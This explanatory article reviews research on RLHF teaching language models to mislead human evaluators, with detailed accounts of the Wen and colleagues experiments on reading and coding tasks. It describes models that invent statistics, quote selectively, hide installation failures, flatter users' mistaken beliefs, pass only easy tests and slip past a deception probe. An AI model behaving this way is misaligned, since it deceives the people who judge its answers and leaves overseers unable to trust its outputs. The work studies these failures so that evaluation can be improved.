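# Whether expert evaluators detect misleading answers that language models learn from training on human approval

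## How training on human approval can favour convincing errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score well on human ratings, or on a second model that predicts those ratings. Developers apply it after the model has learned to write fluent text. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant. For some tasks, such as code that must pass a set of tests, a program can check the answer and supply the reward directly. For most other tasks, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

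However, raters approve answers that look right in the time available, and these can include wrong answers. If wrong answers win approval, training makes the model produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the term "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry) for cases where a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers through ordinary training that nobody designed to have that effect. Earlier researchers had mostly studied intended sophistry, in which they prompted a model to deceive, trained it on bad data or gave it a reward that was easy to game. Wen and colleagues reported that people given a few minutes per answer accepted more wrong answers from a model after ordinary RLHF than before it.

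Hiring better judges is an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on what makes them better, and on whether the model is trained on their approval or they only judge its answers after training.

### From ratings to a trained model

First, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one they think is better. The developer collects many of these choices.

Next the developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices as follows, with r for the score:

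probability that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Correctness affects the scores only through those choices. If raters tend to prefer a certain kind of wrong answer to a right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

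The last step is optimisation. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the idealised outcome of this step, in which each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

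(starting probability) × exp(β × reward)

where β stands for the optimisation pressure. In this idealisation training only reweights answers that the model could already give. A cheaper relative called best-of-N leaves the model as it is, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

The human ratings used in this training are less reliable than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps. This suggests that many of the original choices rested on a slight preference, though not that they were wrong.

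Wu also flipped recorded choices at random before fitting reward models. Flipping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs by only 0.9 of a percentage point, a drop that few quality checks would catch. Halving the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers required flipping about 16% of the choices for a smaller reward model and 33% for a larger one. When half the choices were flipped, making them pure noise, best-of-N selection did not improve the answers' scores from a reward model fitted to the unflipped data. The noisy model's own scores still rose as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

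Flipping the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping the same number of clear-cut pairs. A pair with a good answer and a well-made wrong one is probably close, though Wu did not sort the pairs by correctness. The unflipped reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want.

### Correctness, judgment and proxy reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people conflate in everyday talk about "good answers". The first is correctness, which researchers measure in practice by agreement with a gold label, the answer they treat as true when they score an evaluator's judgment. The second is human judgment, which is what a person decides in limited time. The third is the proxy reward, the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model fitted to human judgments.

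Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. It need not mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that earned a high automatic score with barely readable text, which any reader could have rejected. For unintended sophistry to occur, whatever raises the proxy reward must also persuade the people who later judge the model's answers, even though they take no part in its training. Wen and colleagues expected this to happen because a reward model fitted to human judgments picks up human weaknesses. If people fall for confident rhetoric, the reward model will score it highly, and a model that produces more of it will also persuade the later judges.

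A training evaluator is a person whose approval the language model learns to win, either directly or through a reward model. An outside evaluator checks the finished model's outputs, but their approval played no part in training. Physicians whom a company hires to rate answers during training are training evaluators, while physicians who test the product for a hospital are outside evaluators. The same physicians could do well in one role and badly in the other.

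Three measures describe how well evaluators perform. In an invented example, an evaluator judges 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and approves 50 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

- The human approval rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator judges correct: 66 of 100, or 66%.
- The evaluation error rate is the share of judgments that disagree with the gold label. Here the evaluator rejects 10 right answers and approves 16 wrong ones, which makes 26%.
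- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator judges correct: 16 of 40, or 40%.

Now suppose the model still gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones after training, but the evaluator comes to approve 54 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The evaluator's error rate rises slightly to 30%, and the false positive rate rises sharply to 60%. Approval rises by 12 points to 78%, so anyone who tracked only approval would report an improvement even though the model gave no more right answers than before.

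Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, because a model that learned to answer the easy questions would otherwise leave only the hard ones in the count, and their answers are harder to judge. However, the measure leaves out the errors that training fixes. A low false positive rate can also come from strict evaluators. Someone who rejects every answer scores 0%, so the rate has to be read alongside the share of right answers that the same person rejects.

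### What makes an evaluator expert

"Expert" can refer to at least six different advantages. An evaluator may know the subject, as a cardiologist knows heart disease, or have the general ability to follow an argument quickly in any field. They may also have practice at evaluating, since someone who has graded a thousand model answers has learned where errors tend to occur. Other evaluators have more time, or access to evidence such as the full passage behind an answer or the records of what a program did. Finally, an evaluator may have tools to run the code, search the literature or get a second opinion from software.

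An evaluator can have some of these advantages without the others. A specialist (an evaluator with professional or research knowledge of the answer's field) who has two minutes and no documents may catch fewer errors than a patient amateur with the source text open.

Wen and colleagues use the word "expert" both for the people they recruited to judge answers and for the people who established, without a time limit, which answers were correct. In the reading task, three to five untimed people had determined the right answer, while the judges had three minutes. In the programming task, correct programs had to pass an average of 34 tests that people had written without time pressure, while the judges had ten minutes, in which they could write and run their own tests. The two groups differed mainly in time, evidence and numbers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary how capable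 their judges were.

### An invented example: crude and polished errors

To illustrate the mechanism with made-up figures, suppose a model has given 1,000 wrong answers. Of these, 800 are crude, because they contradict themselves or their code crashes on the first run. The other 200 are polished and seem correct until someone checks the right detail. A novice approves 40% of the crude errors and 80% of the polished ones, while an expert approves 5% and 50%.

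At the start, the novice approves 320 crude and 160 polished errors, a false positive rate of 48%. The expert approves 40 crude and 100 polished errors, a rate of 14%. A simple stand-in for training then keeps only the wrong answers that one of the two approved. New evaluators with the same habits judge the remaining answers.

| Wrong answers that remain | Number | Polished | Novice's false positive rate | Expert's false positive rate |
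|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 48% | 14% |
| Those the novice approved | 480 | 33% | 53% | 20% |
| Those the expert approved | 140 | 71% | 69% | 37% |

The expert's approval shifts the mix of errors much further towards polished ones than the novice's does. The novice is twice as likely to approve a polished error as a crude one, while the expert is ten times as likely, and this ratio determines how the mix changes. An expert who caught both kinds equally well would leave the mix unchanged, however many errors they caught.

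The example separates three similar claims about expertise. The first is that experts accept fewer wrong answers than other people do, which is true in every row. The second is that training on approval does not lead experts to accept more wrong answers. This is false in the example, where an expert not involved in the training accepts 14% of wrong answers before the model trains on a novice's approval and 20% afterwards. The third is that training on experts' own approval would remove the problem. In the example, it removes 86% of the wrong answers, but a new expert accepts 37% of those that remain. Evidence that experts outperform novices at a single point in time supports only the first claim. Testing the other two requires measuring the effect of training.

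The example leaves out what replaces the discarded answers. Training can replace wrong answers with right ones, which is its purpose. If right answers replaced all 520 that the novice rejected, the number of wrong answers the expert approves would fall from 140 to 96, even though the expert's false positive rate would rise. If wrong answers with the new mix replaced them, the expert would approve 200. For training on the expert's approval, the corresponding numbers are 52 and 371. A rising false positive rate can therefore accompany a fall in approved wrong answers if the model has become more accurate, but it means a rise if the model hasn't. Real raters also compare answers side by side, so they can prefer a right answer to a polished wrong one whenever the model produces both.

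### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The acceptance rates above were assumptions. Lang and colleagues derive a similar outcome from the fact that an evaluator often sees less than the AI system does. In their mathematical model, an AI system fully observes the environment it acts in. The evaluator observes only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and rates behaviour by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then selects the behaviour that looks best on average to the evaluator, which may not be the best behaviour.

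Their definitions use the difference between how good a course of events looks and how good it is. This difference is called the overestimation error when the events look better than they are, and the underestimation error when they look worse. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error and is actually worse than the reference policy. Deceptive inflation misleads people into too high an opinion, while overjustification sacrifices real value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

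Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would pass over. The proof assumes that each state of the environment always produces the same observation.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA earns a further 10. A visible failure loses 5 points. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, and a hidden failure loses 5 points plus a penalty r, because people dislike concealment. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped there, or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator thinks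 the probability of a hidden failure is p, the expected score for the silent log is 1 − p(5 + r), while a visible failure scores −4 in total. The silent log therefore gets the better rating whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of concealment to rate the silent log below a visible failure.

Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. An attempt that shows error messages is worth 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt that hides them is worth only 3 points on average but looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator, so RLHF selects it. The evaluator overestimates this attempt by an average of 1.5 points, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation.

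A more suspicious evaluator avoids this error but can cause a different one. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, so that the best course is to install the drivers and stop, which earns 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silent logs conceal failures rates this behaviour at −4.4. The same evaluator rates an openly logged attempt at CUDA at its true average value, −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, because a recorded failure is rated above a silent log. Lang and colleagues liken this problem, called overjustification, to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next steps.

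Letting evaluators see more should help. If they observe everything, their comparisons determine the true value of every course of events up to a constant, and training on those comparisons finds the best policy. Expertise without a fuller log helps less, because it can improve only the evaluator's guess about what the log leaves out. A very good guess would be enough, since Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would rate it correctly on average even without observing anything, though they call this unrealistic. That reasoner needs knowledge of the model, which a specialist in the subject may not have.

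These results come from proofs and from simulations with a handful of states and a synthetic evaluator who chooses as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. When a reader has the whole text but lacks the time or knowledge to take it in, the theorem applies only if we count what the reader misses as unseen. Doing so is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves.

### Evaluators who favour agreement

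Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, can arise even when the evaluator has everything in view. Shapira and colleagues ask when RLHF increases it. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and they split the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under the idealised optimisation described earlier, the share of endorsing answers changes by

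covariance of (endorsing, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

with both terms computed over the starting model's answers. The share grows exactly when endorsing answers tend to carry the larger weights.

The formula works for any trait of an answer, so it also applies to the invented example, with the novice's approval probabilities as the weights. Dividing the covariance between being polished and being approved (0.064) by the average weight (0.48) gives a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of polished answers, from 20% to 33%. For the expert, the covariance is only slightly larger, at 0.072, but the average weight is just 0.14, so the share rises by 51 points. A strict evaluator approves few answers, so those with flaws the evaluator misses make up a large share of the approved ones.

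When optimisation pressure is weak, sycophancy increases if endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to bias among the raters. They measure the bias as the log-odds that raters pick an endorsing answer over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

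Because the average is taken over log-odds, rare but emphatic rejections count for a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that nine in ten endorsing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then favour endorsement in 54% of pairs, yet endorsing answers earn the lower average reward, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. An evaluator who reliably spots one flagrant kind of flattery can have this effect. With these numbers, optimisation increases sycophancy instead once β passes roughly 0.1, because stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which here are the less blatant endorsements. If the starting model endorsed the false belief half the time, then at β = 1 it would do so 57% of the time.

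Shapira and colleagues also measured whether publicly available reward models favour sycophantic answers. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, while the correcting answers scored higher on most of them. As the theory predicts, best-of-N selection raised sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers scored higher and lowered it on the others. Because the answers were generated under instructions to endorse or correct the belief, the 30 to 40% figure is better evidence about the reward models than about what a chat model would say without such instructions. The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

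Shapira and colleagues give two possible reasons why raters favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief, and better-informed raters would help with only the first. The rater may share the user's misconception, which a rater who knew the subject would not. Or the rater may know that the user is wrong and still pick the reply that feels more supportive. In that case, more knowledge would not help, but different instructions might. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person already holds the mistaken belief.

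## The 2024 experiment with readers judging answers about a text

Wen and colleagues tested the mechanism with human evaluators. They trained a language model with RLHF and had the evaluators judge its answers from before and after the training. They did this once with readers judging answers about a long text and once with programmers judging code. The evaluators worked about 150 hours in total. The paper appeared in September 2024, and Wen and colleagues presented it in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference.

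The reading task used Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Several generations of much stronger models have followed it. The results show how training affected one small model of that period, and they don't measure how persuasive current systems are.

### The task and the training

The questions came from QuALITY, a public set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 English words). Each question has four possible answers, and the one treated as correct is the choice of three to five people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, the wrong answer that had drawn the most votes. A model that guessed would therefore be right half the time.

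The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. The evaluators read the argument, but only the choice counted towards correctness, so a right choice with a nonsensical argument was still a correct answer.

Training began with 531 examples of answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, which the model learned to imitate. The result was the starting model. The researchers then applied proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 8,525 questions. They did this separately with two reward models:

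- They fitted the task-specific reward model to 8,525 human judgments of answers to questions of this kind, each with an argument that a person or GPT-4 had written. Khan and colleagues had collected these judgments for a 2024 study of debate, and had told their evaluators to do their best without a time limit.
- They fitted the general reward model to 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two models and say which is better. Developers widely accept this kind of feedback, but it has nothing in particular to do with reading comprehension.

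The training evaluators were therefore Khan and colleagues' judges and the Chatbot Arena users, and the outside evaluators were the readers Wen and colleagues recruited.

### In what sense the readers were experts

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. In a trial, each judged ten arguments and gave written reasons. The researchers then dropped people whose accuracy was very low, especially those who agreed blindly with whatever the model argued, which left 35 people.

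The paper calls its 35 human subjects experts. They were able readers with a little practice at the task, and they had the whole passage in front of them, unlike the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory, who sees only part of what happened. But they were not chosen for their knowledge of the passages' subjects, and they had three minutes for each answer. Reading 3,700 words in that time would require more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed, so the evaluators had to skim or search for the relevant part. The people who provided the gold labels were not subject specialists either, as far as the paper describes them.

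Because of the trial, the group was probably harder to fool than 35 randomly chosen freelancers. This affects how many wrong answers the group accepted overall, but it can't explain a difference between the two models, because the same group judged both.

The researchers assigned questions at random and did not tell evaluators which model had produced an answer. Nobody judged the same question twice, since it would have been easier the second time. Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" (50%) counted as a rejection. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. This pay gave them a reason to look for the truth that a chatbot user who picks the more pleasing reply does not have.

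Each comparison between a trained model and the starting model used 250 questions. The researchers drew 200 from the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, split evenly between the two kinds, and 50 from the questions that only one model answered correctly. This gave many direct comparisons between answers of equal correctness but made the sample unrepresentative of the full set of questions, so the researchers reweighted the judgments before calculating approval, correctness and error rates. If the models were both right or both wrong on 70% of all questions, for example, each of the 200 questions, which make up 80% of the sample, would count as 0.875 of a question, and each of the other 50 would count as 1.5.

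The false positive rate needs no such correction for the mix of the two kinds, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If the balance was exact, each comparison included about 100 of these questions.

### What changed after training

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval rate | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Correctness | little change | down 1.8 points |
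| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% |

With both reward models, people approved more of the model's answers although the model had not become noticeably better at the task. The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate on reading rose "by 24.1%", which is the rise in percentage points with the task-specific reward model. Evaluators in that case accepted wrong answers about 1.6 times as often as before. With the general reward model, the rate rose by 23.5 points, to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

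The starting figures differ between the two columns even though the starting model was the same, probably because the choice of questions depended on which ones the trained model got right.

The changes in approval, error rate and correctness also show where the extra approvals went. Adding approvals and errors together counts every right answer once, as one or the other, and every approved wrong answer twice, as both. This gives

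change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2

where each term is a share of all answers. For the general reward model this is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Of the 9.4 extra approvals per 100 answers, 9.3 went to wrong answers and 0.1 to right ones. For the task-specific reward model, if we treat correctness as unchanged, evaluators approved 10.8 more wrong answers per 100 and 4.8 fewer right ones. These readers had not simply become more trusting, since trusting readers would have approved more of the right answers too. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

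The readers made errors on 41 to 43% of the starting model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, their error rate rose above 50%. This is partly due to the scoring, which counted being unsure about a right answer as an error, but the figures still show how hard the task was in three minutes. Because the readers were already struggling with the starting model, the study can't show whether the error rate of readers who began at 10% would have risen as much.

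The rise in the false positive rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If there were 100 questions with one judgment per answer, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and both rises are more than three times that. To check whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the model before and after training. They used a paired t-test, which tests whether the average change across evaluators differs from zero, and the p-value was 0.003 for both reward models. This is good evidence that the trained models were harder for this kind of reader to judge, but it doesn't show whether a second training run on the same data would have produced an equally persuasive model.

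The researchers considered whether evaluators had tried less hard with the trained model, and found that they used the full three minutes for both models. This is weaker evidence of equal effort than it seems, because evaluators who always run out of time can't show extra effort by taking longer. The result does suggest that they were short of time with both models.

After the model was trained, evaluators also more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. A reader who is certain of a wrong answer has little reason to ask for more time or a second opinion. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities, because the payments did not reward people for reporting exactly how confident they were.

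All these figures are evidence about RLHF only if the training set-up was a fair example of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed that it was, after finding what they consider major bugs in the set-up.

### A fabricated argument and a selective one

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to learn why the trained models' wrong answers were more convincing. Both the starting model and the trained models made up evidence, but the starting model's fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while those of the trained models seemed relevant to the question.

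One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The options were that this could improve publications overall, or that it would bring publishers more money. Both models wrongly chose the second. The starting model's argument was that publishers would no longer need to charge readers, and could therefore spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. This makes little sense, because a publisher that gives up subscriptions doesn't have that money.

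The trained model began its answer with what looked like long quotations from the passage. They cited a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan as showing that a move to open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American economy, and gave similar figures for Australia. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated, but the evaluator agreed with the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics in the article" showed it to be correct.

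An evaluator could have rejected this argument without checking where the numbers came from, because they concern gains to whole economies and the answer was about publishers' income. Anyone with enough time could also have searched the passage for the quotations. An economist might have noticed that the Australian figures don't fit together. The model gave $25.8 million as 0.03% of Australia's GDP, which would make the GDP $86 billion, and then put the government's spending on research at $10.3 billion, or 12% of that. The evaluator, who had three minutes, didn't catch the error in any of these ways.

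Searching for the quotations in the text helps less when the model quotes selectively. Another question was whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The gold label was robots, but both models gave arguments for aliens. The starting model supported this with a line in which a character, Ludovick, tells an old man that everybody is happy. The evaluator pointed out that the quotation had nothing to do with whether the Belphins were robots.

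The trained model chose more convincing evidence. It listed details that suggest the Belphins have an alien origin, such as another solar system and a different physiology, and it quoted lines about coming from beyond the stars and ruling through the power of love. The evaluator wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed. Wen and colleagues note that selective quotation is a challenge even for evaluators who try to check the evidence against the passage. An accurately quoted line can still be false, because characters can lie or be mistaken. To see that the Belphins are robots, a reader has to know the parts of the story that the model left out. Having more time to read therefore helps an evaluator more than skill at spotting invented quotations, and no type of specialist is obviously suited to the task.

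In a third case, someone who knew academic publishing, such as a research librarian, would have spotted the error. The question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, and the wrong option was that hybrid journals follow "green" practices and full journals "gold" ones. The trained model's argument for this option was that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free to read and therefore follow green practices. An evaluator found the logic reasonable. But green open access means that authors deposit a copy of their article in an archive, while paying the journal to make the article free is a form of gold open access. The starting model's argument for the same option described hybrid journals as a mix of gold and green, and the evaluator saw that this contradicted the answer.

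The starting model's arguments also tended to be inconsistent. In one, it defended one option at length and then switched to the other. The trained models more often kept arguing for the option they had chosen. All of this fits the idea that training on approval removes crude errors and leaves polished ones. However, Wen and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred, so we can't work out how many of the wrong answers a specialist or a patient reader would have caught.

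### Training on correctness instead of approval

The increase in false positives might have come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained another model, rewarding it only when it chose the correct option. Evaluators then judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that their training code worked. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the reward models. Wen and colleagues conclude that the earlier models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the proxy reward was flawed.

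This comparison shows that reinforcement learning need not make a model's errors much more persuasive. But it changed two things at once, because the new reward favoured right answers and did not depend on the argument. Training did not reward convincing arguments for any answer, and the model's explanations were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often responded by choosing "not sure", which counted as a rejection. The false positive rate was therefore low partly because evaluators were unpersuaded, whether or not they had found the error.

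A model that gives more correct answers but can't explain them gains little approval, so a developer who relied on the approval rate would have undervalued this model and overvalued the ones trained on approval.

We also can't infer from the comparison what would happen if experts supplied the approval. A reward based on the gold label is like approval from a judge who always knows the right choice and ignores the argument. Human experts read arguments and sometimes make errors, so training could still teach a model to persuade them where they are likely to be wrong. The gold-label reward is also available only for questions that someone has already answered reliably, and developers have little need to substitute human approval on those questions.

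### Whether intended deception is a good model for the unintended kind

Wen and colleagues sort earlier work on misleading models by whether the reward, the training data or the prompt steered the model towards the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training increased sycophancy, but when they tested whether a model could mislead people, they prompted it to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes subtly vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appears in its prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) designed flawed rewards that led a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery.

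Other studies found reward hacking that misled no one. In one, a program learning a boat-racing game steered in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly. Wen and colleagues call behavior unintended sophistry only if it actually misleads people and the reward, data and prompt were not designed to encourage it.

The boundary is less clear than these criteria suggest. Every proxy reward has flaws, and its designers usually know about some of them. A researcher can choose a reward model that is easy to exploit without wanting the language model to deceive anyone. The criteria also don't measure how closely the flaws in the experiment's reward resemble those in a developer's own training, which is what matters for ordinary RLHF.

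A method for catching deliberate deception might fail on the unintended kind. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its output. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had earlier built a probe from very little material. They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gives a direction in the space of activations. To score a new output, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

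This simple probe detected the sleeper agent's bad code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations and searching over several settings, including which layer to read. Even with the best settings, the probe did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model, and they do not specify which of their trained models this was.

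Reporting only the best result favours the probe, so its failure is fairly convincing evidence that this method doesn't work here. The probe probably failed because the two models had learned different things. The sleeper agent had been built with two modes, normal and malicious, and the probe could detect which one was active. A model that has learned to argue well for whatever answer it gives may have no separate mode for wrong answers. It may not even represent those answers as wrong, in which case a probe couldn't detect them. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one family of probes. Still, their result means that a tool's success at catching a model deliberately built to deceive is poor evidence that it will help people judge ordinary model outputs.

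### The ability of the evaluators

Wen and colleagues suggest that unintended sophistry could fool developers too. Developers usually notice a failed training run by reading a few outputs, but these outputs look good on a quick read. No developers took part as evaluators, so it is unknown whether they would do as badly as the Upwork readers. They might do better, because they know how their model was trained and can take as long as they like over an answer.

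The paper also lists limits of the study. The study covered only questions about long texts and short programming problems. Evaluators could only say how confident they were that an answer was correct, and more detailed feedback, such as marking doubtful sentences, might have been more reliable.

The experiment's most important limit on the question of expertise is that the researchers did not vary how capable the evaluators were. All the readers had passed the same trial and had the same time limit. Wen and colleagues suggest studying how the conclusions change with less or more capable people. Still, the error rate did not rise for 29% of readers with the task-specific reward model and 24% with the general one. These readers may have been more skilled or lucky in the questions they drew.

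## The 2024 experiment with programmers judging code

The other half of the study used evaluators whose skills fitted the task better. Wen and colleagues gave programmers ten minutes to judge each short Python program, compared with the three minutes given to the readers. The design was otherwise much the same, with 250 problems.

The experiment used problems from APPS, a public collection of hard algorithmic exercises, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code-writing model. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 problems produced the starting model, which then went through reinforcement learning on another 2,165. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

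### The ten evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly university students of computer science or electronic engineering. All had Python experience, and some had taken part in programming competitions. Each judged ten programs in a trial. The researchers then kept ten people, dropping those who cheated, for example by handing in verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, and those who were very careless, for example by typing a test in the wrong format and blaming the program when it failed.

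These ten programmers had some of an expert's advantages. They knew the subject, could see the whole program, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The interface blocked copying, so they could not easily consult another AI system. They were closer to being specialists than the readers were, but Wen and colleagues do not say that any of them had worked as a software engineer.

### A reward that imitates a checker's habits

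Fitting a reward model takes thousands of human judgments, and no large enough collection existed for this task. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule to stand in for the evaluators. In a pilot study, their evaluators relied heavily on small tests, writing 2.4 per program on average and avoiding complicated inputs such as large numbers. The rule copied this habit by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

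This training used no human ratings. It counts as RLHF only in the sense that the rule predicts what human raters would have said, so the quality of the prediction matters. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was close to the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and true correctness was lower, at 0.49, so these programmers' approval was a better guide to whether a program passed two easy tests than to whether it was correct.

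The rule imitated the habits of the study's own evaluators, unlike the reward models in the reading task. This is the closest the study comes to training a model on the approval of the people who later check its work. The rule still differs from real approval, because evaluators also read the code and may reject a program that passes both tests. A model trained on their actual verdicts might have learned different tricks.

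### More approval for wrong programs

After the model was trained on human approval, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%.

If correctness did not change, the formula used for the readers gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 more wrong programs approved per 100, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For each point that correctness did rise, half a point of that approval would have gone to correct programs instead.

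The programmers had a lower error rate on the starting model than the readers, whose error rates were above 40%. But after training, the programmers' false positive rate rose to 1.6 times its earlier level, about the same increase as the readers' 1.5 or 1.6 times. The programmers then accepted a slightly larger share of wrong outputs than the readers had accepted before training. The two tasks differ too much for us to attribute the programmers' lower rates to skill, but their skill clearly didn't prevent the increase.

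The statistical evidence is weaker than for the readers, mostly because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would have got worse only about 1% of the time. The paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of each person's change, gave a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 for the readers. Given that p-value and an average rise of about 14 points, the individual changes probably had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Much of this spread could be due to chance, since each evaluator probably judged only about 25 programs from each model.

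Wen and colleagues had better data on effort here than in the reading task. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model, and those tests differed more from one another. Lower effort therefore does not explain why they did worse with the trained model. But both averages are within a minute of the ten-minute limit, which suggests that many evaluators ran out of time.

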